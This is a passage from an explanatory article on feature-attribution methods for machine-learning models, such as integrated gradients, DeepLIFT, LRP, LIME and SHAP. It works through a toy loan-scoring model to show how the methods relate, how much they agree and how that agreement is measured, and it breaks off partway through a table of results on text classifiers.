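# Independence of feature-attribution methods in comparative evaluations

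## What are feature-attribution methods and how are they compared?

A feature-attribution method scores each input feature by how much it contributed to one prediction of a machine-learning model. The features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. The list of scores is called the *attribution* of that prediction. People who build models use attributions to find bugs and to explain decisions to customers and managers.

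Dozens of these methods exist, and practitioners usually use more than one. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Many of the methods reuse one another's calculations, so whether their results count as separate opinions depends on how the methods are related.

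A toy loan model makes the differences easy to see. Suppose a bank scores applicants on income, savings and debt, each in units of $10,000, by the rule

$$\text{score} = \min(\text{income} + \text{savings},\ 4) - \text{debt}.$$

An applicant's score is income plus savings, capped at 4, minus debt. An applicant with income 3, savings 2 and debt 1 scores 4 − 1 = 3. How much of that 3 comes from the income?

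### Baselines and value functions

A feature's contribution to a model's output can be measured only against a reference input, called the *baseline*. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that people who blame a cause implicitly imagine the situation without it. The baseline represents that situation for a model. A common baseline is a black image for image classifiers and a vector of zeros for text models.

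For the loan, one possible baseline is an applicant with no income, savings or debt, who scores 0. Another is the average applicant. The choice can change the sign of a feature's contribution. A debt of 1 lowers the score by a point compared with the empty applicant, but raises it by a point compared with the average applicant if the average debt is 2. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, give a similar case from simulated data, in which a feature averages 2 and adds its own value to the outcome. Its average contribution is 2 with a baseline of zero and 0 with its own mean as the baseline.

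Some methods need more than a baseline, because they look at what happens when several features are missing at once. They need a *value function*, a rule $v(S)$ that says what the model outputs when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three common rules:

- Fill in the missing features from a single baseline. With the empty applicant as baseline, $v(\{\text{income}\}) = \min(3 + 0, 4) - 0 = 3$.
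- Fill them in from many reference applicants in turn and average the outputs (the *marginal* or *interventional* rule).
- Average only over cases that share the known values (the *conditional* rule).

The conditional and marginal rules agree when the features are statistically independent, but generally not otherwise. Income and savings usually rise together, so under the conditional rule a high income implies some savings and gets credit for them. The marginal rule avoids this, but it requires scoring unusual combinations of features that may never have appeared in the training data, such as one applicant's large income with another's empty savings account.

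### Nine methods on one applicant

The simplest attribution is the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for image classifiers with a single backward pass, arguing that a linear function approximates the model near the input. The loan applicant's income and savings sum to 5, which is past the ceiling, so a small change in either does not change the output. The gradient is therefore 0 for both and −1 for debt.

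*Gradient × input* multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, which turns a sensitivity into an estimated contribution. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input went to zero, so it implicitly uses a baseline of zero. Here the scores are again 0, 0 and −1.

In real networks, the gradient can change sharply between images that look identical to a person. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) therefore averaged the gradients of many copies of the input, each with random noise added. They saw little visible change beyond 50 copies. With noise of standard deviation 1 on each loan feature, about 24% of the copies drop below the ceiling, so income and savings each score 0.24.

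*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\bigl(b + t\,(x - b)\bigr)\, dt,$$

where $\partial_i f$ is the gradient of the model $f$ for feature $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

The score reaches the ceiling 80% of the way from the empty applicant to the real one. Income therefore gets 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, savings get 1.6 and debt gets −1. These attributions add up to 3, exactly the gap between the two applicants' scores. Adding up to the gap in this way is called *completeness*.

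DeepLIFT (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*) produces a similar decomposition without the integral. It runs the network on the input and on the baseline, measures how much each neuron's activation differs between the two, and passes those differences back to the features in a single sweep. In the loan model, the capped part rises by 4 while the sum feeding it rises by 5, so the ratio is 0.8 and the scores are again 2.4, 1.6 and −1.

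Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides the output score backward through the network, layer by layer. Each neuron passes its share to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, and several variants of this rule exist. A neural network could implement the ceiling as 4 − max(0, 4 − income − savings). For this applicant the max unit outputs zero, so the basic rule passes nothing back through it. Debt gets −1, income and savings get 0, and the rest goes to the constant 4.

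*Occlusion* uses only the network's inputs and outputs. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. Setting the applicant's income to zero cuts the score from 3 to 1, so income gets an attribution of 2. The same test gives savings 1 and debt −1.

LIME generalises this to removing many features at once. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) switch off random subsets of features, give more weight to samples closer to the original, and fit a simple linear model to the outputs. The model's coefficients are the attribution. They normally restrict the fit to a handful of features. Without that restriction, LIME gives 2.2, 1.2 and −1 for the loan features when it is fitted to all eight on/off combinations and a sample's weight falls to a quarter for each feature removed.

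The *Shapley value* comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. It adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages what each feature brings on arrival. With $N$ the set of all $d$ features,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

Income adds 3 if it is included before savings and 2 if it is included after, so its value is the average, 2.5. Savings add 2 or 1, depending on the order, so their value is 1.5. The formula sums over every subset of features, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. Beyond that, software usually has to approximate. Lundberg and Lee built the widely used SHAP methods on this formula in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They used the conditional rule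 as the value function and gave several approximations to it.

| Method (zero baseline where one applies) | Income | Savings | Debt | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.24 | −1 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| LIME | 2.2 | 1.2 | −1 | 2.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.4 | 1.6 | −1 | 3 |
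| DeepLIFT | 2.4 | 1.6 | −1 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 3 |

All of these rows are correct. A little more income would not help this applicant, and losing all of it would lower the score by 2 points. Koenen and Wright argue that much of the disagreement people observe between methods comes from differences in how the methods measure effects, and less from differences in the quality of the explanations.

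### Measuring agreement

*Agreement* is the similarity of two attributions of the same prediction. Researchers mostly compare the order of the features rather than their raw scores. Of the 25 practitioners Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable.

A version of the loan model has a fourth feature, years at the current address. Method A ranks the features in the order income, savings, debt, years, while Method B ranks them savings, income, years, debt.

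*Kendall's tau* looks at every pair of features and checks whether both methods put the pair in the same order. Four features make six pairs. A and B disagree on income against savings and on debt against years, and they agree on the other four, so

$$\tau = \frac{4 - 2}{6} \approx 0.33.$$

Tau is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for random ones. Krishna and colleagues use a closely related measure, pairwise rank agreement, which is the fraction of pairs in the same order. Here that is 4/6, or 0.67. This represents the same level of agreement as tau, but the number is much higher because random orders average one half instead of 0.

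*Spearman correlation* is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to the ranks. If no ranks are tied, it equals $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between a feature's two ranks and $n$ is the number of features. In the example, each of the four features moves by one place, so the correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

*Top-k feature agreement* is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked features that appear in both lists. For $k = 2$, both lists contain income and savings, so the agreement is 1. For $k = 1$, the lists contain different features, so it is 0.

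So the same pair of rankings scores 0.33, 0.6, 0.67, 1 or 0 depending on the measure, and an agreement figure means little unless the measure is reported with it. Signs also need to be compared separately, because top-k lists usually rank features by the size of their scores and ignore whether those scores are positive or negative. One of the interviewed data scientists had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

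SmoothGrad, LIME and sampled Shapley values use random numbers, so running them again with a different seed gives somewhat different scores. A method's agreement with its own rerun is its *self-agreement*. When self-agreement is low, poor agreement with another method may be mostly due to noise.

### Measuring quality

High agreement between two attributions doesn't show that either is good. For real models, there are no known correct attributions to check against, which is why Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye. Researchers usually rely instead on a *faithfulness measure*, which scores how well an attribution matches the model's behaviour. Most of these measures remove the features with the largest attribution scores, typically ignoring sign, and record how far the model's output falls. For the loan applicant, integrated gradients ranks income first, and removing income lowers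 the output from 3 to 1. The gradient ranks debt first, but removing debt raises the output to 4, so integrated gradients does much better on this test.

To produce a *deletion curve*, evaluators repeat the step until no features remain and summarise the outputs by the area under the curve. To produce an *insertion curve*, they start from an empty input and add the features back, most important first.

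Removing a feature raises the baseline problem again. Evaluators set the feature to zero, replace it with some other baseline, draw a plausible value given the remaining features, or retrain the model without it. Sundararajan and colleagues object that an altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output could drop for that reason alone. They found no empirical test that could separate the faults of the attribution method from those of the model or the altered data, so they turned to axioms. Koenen and Wright instead use simulated data with known effects, which lets them check attributions against correct answers, but only for models simple enough to simulate.

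### Four uses of a comparison, and the counting problem in each

Every comparison starts from a list of methods, and someone has to decide which methods count as separate entries. For example, integrated gradients with a zero baseline and with an average baseline could be one entry or two. Four terms help with this decision. A method's *target quantity* is the exact mathematical quantity it computes or tries to approximate. An *estimator* is a procedure for calculating that quantity, with its own error. A *variant* changes another method's baseline, sampling, averaging or approximation. A *family* is a group of methods that share a target quantity or a core computation.

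Some studies measure how much methods agree, and usually report an average over all pairs. This average depends on which methods are included. Suppose three unrelated methods have a tau of 0.2 with each other, and a study adds a near-copy of one of them. The copy agrees almost perfectly with its original and has a tau of 0.2 with the other two. The average over the six pairs is then about 0.33, up from 0.2, although the model and the original methods haven't changed.

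Benchmarks rank methods by quality. A method that scores below integrated gradients drops one place if the benchmark lists integrated gradients once, and probably three places if it lists three variants. A family with many variants also has more chances of placing one at the top by luck.

Another use is to combine several attributions into one, most simply by averaging them. For the applicant's income, the average of gradient × input and the Shapley value is (0 + 2.5)/2 = 1.25. Adding integrated gradients as a third method raises the average to 1.63, while adding LRP instead lowers it to 0.83, because a family of methods has more weight in the average when more of its members are included.

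Analysts also use multiple methods for corroboration, trusting a finding more because several methods support it. Miscounting does the most damage in this use because the number of methods is the evidence. Suppose an analyst runs the gradient, gradient × input and LRP on the loan applicant and reads the attributions as contributions. All three assign income exactly 0, so the analyst concludes that income played no part in the decision. But removing income lowers the applicant's score from 3 to 1. The three zeros all come from the same flat stretch above the ceiling, so the second and third add no evidence to the first.

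## Which methods are built from or reduce to one another?

The three zeros for the loan applicant's income had to match because the network version of the loan model uses only rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. In such a network, gradient × input and LRP's basic rule are the same calculation, and both are zero wherever the gradient is zero.

Other pairs of methods are less closely related. KernelSHAP and LIME share most of their code but usually produce different attribution scores. SmoothGrad and one form of LIME agree only after many samples. Each of these relations holds only under certain conditions, which surveys sometimes get wrong.

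### Where each method reads the gradient

Several methods multiply a feature's value by an average of its gradient. With a baseline of zero, they all have the form

$$\text{attribution}_i = x_i \times \bigl(\text{average of } \partial_i f \text{ over some set of points}\bigr).$$

With a zero baseline, gradient × input and integrated gradients both multiply a feature's value by a gradient, but they take the gradient at different points. Gradient × input uses only the input itself, while integrated gradients averages along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Occlusion has the same form, although it never computes a gradient. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) points out that the change in output when one feature goes to zero equals the feature's value times its average gradient along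 the way, with the other features fixed. The Shapley value repeats that calculation for every combination of the other features being present or absent.

Take $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6. The gradient for $x_1$ is simply $x_2$.

- Gradient × input reads it at the input, where $x_2 = 3$, so $x_1$ gets 2 × 3 = 6.
- Occlusion moves only $x_1$. The other feature stays at 3, and $x_1$ again gets 6.
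- On the straight line, $x_2$ rises evenly from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 3.
- The Shapley value averages the case with $x_2$ present (3) and the case with it absent (0). That is 1.5 as well, so the score is 3.

By the same reasoning, $x_2$ gets the same four numbers. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value are different methods, but a test on this function alone would not distinguish them. They give different scores for $x_1$ when it is squared. For $f = x_1^2 x_2$, the output is 12 and the gradient for $x_1$ is $2x_1x_2$. At a fraction $t$ of the way along the line, the gradient equals $12t^2$, which averages 4, so integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 8. The Shapley value gives it 6, the average of 0 if $x_1$ is added first and 12 if it is added second.

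| Method, baseline zero, at (2, 3) | $x_1x_2$ | $x_1^2x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient × input | (6, 6) | (24, 12) |
| Occlusion | (6, 6) | (12, 12) |
| Integrated gradients | (3, 3) | (8, 4) |
| Shapley value | (3, 3) | (6, 6) |

Gradient × input is twice integrated gradients in the first column and three times in the second. In general, if scaling the whole input by $t$ scales the output by $t^k$, gradient × input is $k$ times integrated gradients. The two methods then give different scores but rank the features identically, so they count as copies under any rank-based measure of agreement.

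Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the general rule that integrated gradients divides the credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally. In their example, $x_1^{100}x_2$, the first feature gets 100/101 of the credit under integrated gradients and half under Shapley. They call the equal split naive. This criticism seems fair if credit should follow how often a feature enters the product, but the Shapley value is based on the effect of removing features, and removing either one here brings the output to zero.

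The two methods do have a common ancestry. Integrated gradients is the Aumann–Shapley method for sharing costs, brought over from economics. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also list four properties that both methods have:

- completeness;
- linearity, so that the attribution of a sum of models is the sum of their attributions;
- a score of zero for any feature the model ignores;
- no negative scores if the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input.

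For smooth models, any method with these properties is an average over paths from the baseline to the input along which no feature reverses direction. Integrated gradients uses only the straight path. The Shapley value averages over all $n!$ paths that switch the $n$ features on one at a time. The two methods gave the loan applicant's income slightly different scores because the straight path raises income and savings together, while the Shapley paths raise them one after the other.

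With the same baseline, the methods agree exactly on any polynomial model in which the features within each term are all raised to the same power, where each feature is measured as its difference from its baseline value. There is no reason to expect them to agree exactly on a neural network.

### Backward rules in ReLU networks

LRP and DeepLIFT pass the output back through the network by rules of their own. Ancona and colleagues showed that both amount to ordinary backpropagation with one change. Backpropagation follows every path from the output to a feature, multiplying the weights on the path and the slope $\sigma'(z)$ of the activation function $\sigma$ at each neuron, where $z$ is the neuron's input. The two methods replace that slope with a ratio:

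$$\text{LRP: } \frac{\sigma(z)}{z} \qquad\qquad \text{DeepLIFT: } \frac{\sigma(z) - \sigma(\bar z)}{z - \bar z}$$

Here $\bar z$ is the neuron's input when the network runs on the baseline. The attribution is the result multiplied by $x_i$ for LRP, or by $x_i - b_i$ for DeepLIFT. The DeepLIFT result covers its original "Rescale" rule, but not the later RevealCancel rule.

For LRP, the argument goes one layer at a time. LRP assigns a neuron's input $i$ the fraction $w_i x_i / z$ of the neuron's relevance. At the output, that relevance is $\sigma(z)$, so the input's share is $w_i x_i$ times $\sigma(z)/z$. Like the output's relevance, this share is a neuron's activation times a multiplier, so the same step can be repeated back to the features.

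LRP and gradient × input are identical in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. At each nonlinearity, gradient × input uses the slope of the activation function, and LRP uses the ratio of its output to its input $z$. For a ReLU, both are 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. With a tanh activation they differ, and at $z = 1$ the slope is 0.42 and the ratio is 0.76.

Sarpong and Commey state this identity for ReLU networks without biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs. The proof also works with biases, as long as each bias is included in $z$ and keeps its share of the relevance. For example, the two methods agree on the loan network, which has a bias of 4. The identity would fail if an implementation left the bias out of the denominator or used a large stabiliser, the normally small number added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

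**LRP and DeepLIFT.** DeepLIFT with a zero baseline reduces to LRP if the network has no biases and $\sigma(0) = 0$. An input of zeros then produces zeros at every neuron, so every $\bar z$ is 0 and the two methods use the same ratio. They differ on the loan network, whose hidden unit has a bias of 4. That unit receives 4 − income − savings, which is −1 for the applicant and 4 for the zero baseline. LRP's ratio is 0/(−1) = 0, and DeepLIFT's is (0 − 4)/(−1 − 4) = 0.8. As a result, LRP attributes 0 to income and DeepLIFT attributes 2.4.

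Lundberg and Lee correctly describe LRP as DeepLIFT with the reference activations of all neurons set to zero. Readers can easily mistake this for DeepLIFT with a zero *input*, which is a different method if the network has biases.

The activation function can also break this identity. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 near $z = 0$, so at $z = 0.01$ LRP's ratio is about 50, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP concentrated its scores on a few features in networks with sigmoid or softplus activations, and they suspected this ratio was the cause.

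In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline therefore also equals gradient × input. On such a network, gradient × input, LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all give the same attributions, so they count as one method in a comparison. Occlusion and the Shapley value can differ from them and from each other. For max(0, $x_2 - x_1$) at (2, 3), the four methods give (−2, 3), occlusion gives (−2, 1) and Shapley gives (−1, 2).

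**DeepLIFT and integrated gradients** matched on the loan model despite its bias, because the model has a single layer of nonlinear units. As the input moves along the straight line from the baseline, each unit's $z$ moves at a constant rate from $\bar z$ to $z$, so the unit's average slope along the line equals DeepLIFT's ratio.

With more layers, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients no longer always agree, because the average of a product of slopes generally differs from the product of their averages. For example, max(0, max(0, $x_1 - 1$) + $x_2 - 2$) outputs 2 at (2, 3). DeepLIFT attributes 0.5 of this to $x_1$ and 1.5 to $x_2$, while integrated gradients attributes 0.8 to $x_1$ and 1.2 to $x_2$.

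Ancona and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with integrated gradients on image classifiers up to the size of Inception V3 and on two text models, using a thousand inputs per dataset. They picked random sets of features and correlated the summed attributions with the change in output when those features were set to zero. They found that the two methods behaved very similarly in most cases and concluded that DeepLIFT is a good, faster approximation of integrated gradients.

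The exception was a recurrent text model, whose gates multiply signals together. The function max(0, $x_1 - 1$) × max(0, $x_2$) illustrates the problem. At (2, 3) it equals 3. Integrated gradients attributes 2.25 to $x_1$ and 0.75 to $x_2$, while the modified-gradient form of DeepLIFT attributes 3 to each, so its scores add up to twice the output.

Sarpong and Commey write that DeepLIFT converges to integrated gradients for small input increments. This is true for smooth networks, but the gradient times the increment also converges to integrated gradients, because every smooth function is approximately linear over small increments. The result does not establish that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree when the baseline is as far from the input as a black image.

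**Linear models.** Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient × input, integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion are equivalent when the model behaves linearly. They observed this in a very shallow network that classified film reviews. The plain gradient can give a different ranking even for a linear model. In their example, a model predicts a person's future capital as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$ from investments of \$100,000 and \$1,000. The gradient ranks the second investment higher (10 against 1.05), but multiplying each gradient by its input ranks the first higher (\$105,000 against \$10,000).

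### Averages over many baselines

With a black baseline, integrated gradients can't mark a black pixel as important, since that pixel never changes. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, therefore averaged integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data. They named the result *expected gradients*. The name GradientSHAP, or GradSHAP, refers to the same method. Its formula is

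$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{b,\,t}\Bigl[(x_i - b_i)\;\partial_i f\bigl(b + t\,(x - b)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $b$ is a random baseline and $t$ a random point between 0 and 1. Drawing the two together means that each sample needs only one gradient. Integrated gradients typically needs 20 to 300 for a single baseline.

If the baseline is fixed, GradientSHAP is a noisy estimate of integrated gradients. If the baseline varies, the quantity being estimated also changes. Suppose the loan comparison uses two reference applicants, the empty one and one with income 2, savings 1 and debt 2.

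| Integrated gradients against | Income | Savings | Debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty applicant | 2.4 | 1.6 | −1 |
| Second applicant | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Average of both (GradientSHAP) | 1.45 | 1.05 | 0 |

GradientSHAP gives debt a score of zero here, although neither of its ingredients does.

Expected gradients and integrated gradients may give similar results when the baselines resemble one another. Erion and colleagues compared the two methods on 18 faithfulness measures with synthetic data. Expected gradients did better on 17, mostly by small margins. On one typical measure, expected gradients scored 3.73 and integrated gradients 3.67, while the plain gradient scored 0.10.

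Despite its name, GradientSHAP doesn't generally converge to Shapley values. For $x_1^2x_2$ with a baseline of zero and an output of 12, its attributions approach (8, 4) as the number of samples grows, while the Shapley values are (6, 6).

DeepSHAP extends DeepLIFT in the same way that GradientSHAP extends integrated gradients. Koenen and Wright describe it as the average of DeepLIFT's results over several baselines. On the loan model, with the same two applicants as baselines, it gives the same 1.45, 1.05 and 0 as GradientSHAP, because DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree there. Lundberg and Lee originally used the name for a different calculation, which took the average input as its only baseline and replaced DeepLIFT's rules for components such as max pooling with exact Shapley values of the component. Using a single applicant halfway between the two as the baseline gives similar values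 of 1.43, 1.07 and 0.

The same averaging works for almost any method that has a baseline. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) applies it to integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews later variants, including Shapley Integrated Gradients, which picks its set of baselines to imitate the feature subsets in the Shapley formula.

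### LIME's regression with other settings

Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's weighted regression returns Shapley values if it uses squared error, puts no penalty on the coefficients and gives each subset of $s$ out of $M$ features the weight

$$\pi(s) = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\, (M - s)}.$$

KernelSHAP is LIME's regression with weights chosen so that the fitted scores are Shapley values. The weights on the empty and full feature sets are infinite, which forces the fit to match the model exactly at both, so the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the two sets. A Shapley value is a difference of averages, and least squares also computes averages. The remaining weights make the regression compute the averages that define the Shapley values.

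For the three loan features, the six remaining subsets all have weight 1/3, and the best fit gives the Shapley values, 2.5, 1.5 and −1. LIME's values of 2.2, 1.2 and −1 came from the same eight combinations and outputs, with different weights. Debt gets −1 from both methods because its effect doesn't depend on the other features, so a linear fit captures it under any weights.

With more features, the weights used by KernelSHAP and LIME differ a lot. When there are ten features, KernelSHAP gives a subset of one or nine features 70 times the weight of a subset of five. LIME gives high weight only to samples close to the original, where most features are still present.

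LIME as people normally run it differs in further ways. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) writes it out with an exponential weight and a penalty on squared coefficients, which pulls the scores towards zero. For tables, LIME also sorts each numeric feature into bins before the fit. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) lists this step and the weights as the two key differences from KernelSHAP. As a result, LIME's scores usually violate completeness or consistency. (Consistency means that a feature's score never falls when the model changes to rely on it more.)

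KernelSHAP matches the Shapley values exactly only if it uses every subset of features. With many features it has to sample subsets, which introduces error. It also needs to use the same value function as the method it is compared with.

**SmoothGrad and continuous LIME.** A more surprising link joins LIME to the gradient methods. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, defined a variant called C-LIME. It adds Gaussian noise to the features instead of switching them off. Then it fits an ordinary linear regression with no weights, no penalty and no bins. They proved that C-LIME and SmoothGrad have the same expected result:

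$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla f(a)\bigr] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}\bigl(a, f(a)\bigr),$$

where $a$ is the noisy input and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the noise. The left side is SmoothGrad. The right side is the textbook formula for regression slopes. They are equal because of Stein's lemma, which for one feature says that a Gaussian input's covariance with $f$ is its variance times the average slope of $f$. Integration by parts proves it.

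With noise of standard deviation 1, C-LIME and SmoothGrad therefore both give the loan applicant's income an attribution of 0.24. The on/off version of LIME gave 2.2, about nine times as much, so the theorem's equivalence between C-LIME and SmoothGrad does not extend to that version.

Agreement between C-LIME and SmoothGrad also depends on the number of samples. In theory, C-LIME needs many more than SmoothGrad when there are many features, because its bound on the samples required grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, while SmoothGrad's grows only with the logarithm. Agarwal and colleagues trained small networks on simulated data, Polish company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions. In their experiments, about 100 noisy copies of each input were enough for the two methods to converge on all three datasets, though convergence was slower with more noise or a less accurate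 model.

The other condition is that the model's output must not jump. Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but integration by parts fails if the function jumps. Suppose a rule outputs 1 for incomes above 3 and 0 otherwise, and the applicant's income is exactly 3. The gradient is zero on both sides of the step, so SmoothGrad gives 0 with any number of samples, while C-LIME gives about 0.40. The equivalence therefore covers ordinary neural networks but not decision trees.

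*GLIME* (2023) treats KernelSHAP, the gradient and SmoothGrad as one LIME-like procedure with different settings. The methods are therefore related in implementation, but their scores still depend on the settings.

### Backward methods as games

The modified-gradient form of Ancona and colleagues does not cover the αβ rule, a common version of LRP. This rule separates the positive contributions to a neuron from the negative ones and divides each contribution by its group's total. It then multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by −β, usually with α − β = 1.

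The difference from the basic rule can be large. At the loan network's output, the constant contributes 4 and debt contributes −1, for a score of 3. The basic rule gives debt −1. With α = 2 and β = 1, debt gets −3, the whole negative share, because it is the only negative contribution. With α = 1 and β = 0, it gets 0. In a paper that reports only "LRP", the name could refer to any of these rules.

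*Playing the Network Backward* (Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes the gradient and the αβ rule in one framework, as two-player games that start at the output and move back one layer at a time.

In the game for the gradient, the player whose turn it is decides at each neuron whether to stop or continue. Under best play, the players continue through active neurons and stop at inactive ones. If a player continues, the game moves to a random neuron in the layer below, with probability proportional to the size of the connecting weight. If that weight is negative, the turn passes to the opponent. Each route is therefore weighted by the product of the sizes of its connecting weights, and the sign of the product depends on whose turn it is at the end. The gradient for a feature is the total weight of the routes that reach it on the first player's turn, minus the total for those that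 reach it on the second player's.

In the game for the αβ rule, the players choose the next neuron and have a built-in preference for spreading their choices. Optimal play divides the traffic among neurons in proportion to their contributions, as LRP does. The special case α = 1, β = 0 is the same rule as Excitation Backprop, which other researchers had introduced under that name. SHAP is based on a different game, in which the players are the features and the network's internal computation is not used.

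The gradient and αβ-LRP come from two different games described in the same terms, which doesn't make them near-copies. On a vision transformer, Zimmermann and colleagues scored how much of each attribution fell inside the labelled object. The αβ rule scored 0.51, which was closer to the plain gradient's 0.41 than to the 0.64 of another LRP rule.

The framework can also be used to compare the routes that lead to the heatmaps instead of the heatmaps themselves. When Zimmermann and colleagues randomized a trained network's weights layer by layer, the routes changed almost completely, but some heatmaps kept part of their structure. Across images, the distance between routes was almost unrelated to the similarity of the maps (absolute Spearman correlation of at most 0.19). Very different calculations can produce similar attributions, so a high agreement score can't establish that two methods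 are related.

Their exact results hold for ReLU networks. For transformers, the αβ result holds only if the attention pattern and normalisation statistics stay fixed at their values for the input. They also stress that a network's architecture doesn't determine a single game. The framework is one way of describing these methods, and other descriptions may be just as good.

### The relations side by side

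Each row assumes the same model, input and baseline for both methods unless it says otherwise.

| Pair | Relation | Conditions | What breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP (basic rule) and gradient × input | Identity | Only ReLU nonlinearities; biases keep their share; negligible stabiliser | Tanh, sigmoid and similar activations; the αβ rule; attention layers |
| LRP (basic rule) and DeepLIFT-Rescale | Identity | Zero baseline; no biases; activation is 0 at 0 | Any bias that changes the reference activations; sigmoid or softplus |
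| Integrated gradients and gradient × input | Identity | Zero baseline; ReLU network without biases | Biases; for other models that scale as a power of the input, only the ranking survives |
| DeepLIFT-Rescale and integrated gradients | Identity with one nonlinear layer, approximation with more | No multiplication between signals | Gates and attention; depth widens the gap |
| GradientSHAP and integrated gradients | Sampling estimate | One fixed baseline | Several baselines, which change the target; few samples |
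| DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT | Shared code | Equal with one common baseline and the same rules | Several baselines; special rules for max pooling |
| KernelSHAP and LIME | Shared code | Equal with the Shapley weights, no penalty and no bins | LIME's default settings |
| KernelSHAP and the Shapley value | Identity with all subsets, otherwise a sampling estimate | Same value function | Too few sampled subsets |
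| SmoothGrad and C-LIME | Limit of many samples | Same Gaussian noise; no weights, penalty or bins | Models with jumps; few samples; on/off LIME |
| SmoothGrad and the gradient | Limit of vanishing noise | Gradient continuous at the input | Noise large enough to cross a bend, as in the loan model |
| Integrated gradients and the Shapley value | Shared axioms, equal on some models | Polynomial model with equal powers within each product, measured from the baseline | Unequal powers; caps and thresholds on sums |
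| Occlusion and gradient × input | Equal on some models | Zero baseline; output changes linearly as each feature alone goes to zero | Curvature or a threshold on the way |
| αβ-LRP and the gradient | Shared framework | ReLU network; each has its own game | Never equal in general |

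## How much does shared computation raise measured agreement?

Comparisons of attribution methods often include related methods, such as integrated gradients and GradientSHAP. Their effect on the average agreement depends on how strongly they agree with each other and on what share of the compared pairs they make up. A study of text classifiers reports both figures.

### Five methods on five text datasets

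*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP, mainly to see how well they agree with attention weights. Some language models compute these weights to set how much each word counts.

Two of their five datasets, SST-2 and IMDb, contain film reviews that a model labels as positive or negative. MNLI and SNLI contain pairs of sentences, and the model predicts whether one implies the other. The fifth contains pairs of questions from Quora, some of which are duplicates. For each dataset they trained a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, and DistilBERT, a small transformer. They trained every model three times with different random seeds and explained 500 test examples each time.

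The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in an example. The published tables list the five datasets separately, and the values below are averages across them for each of the ten pairs.

| Pair | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP | 0.824 | 0.477 |
| DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP | 0.710 | 0.517 |
| DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP | 0.535 | 0.119 |
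| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.527 | 0.113 |
| GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP | 0.475 | 0.093 |
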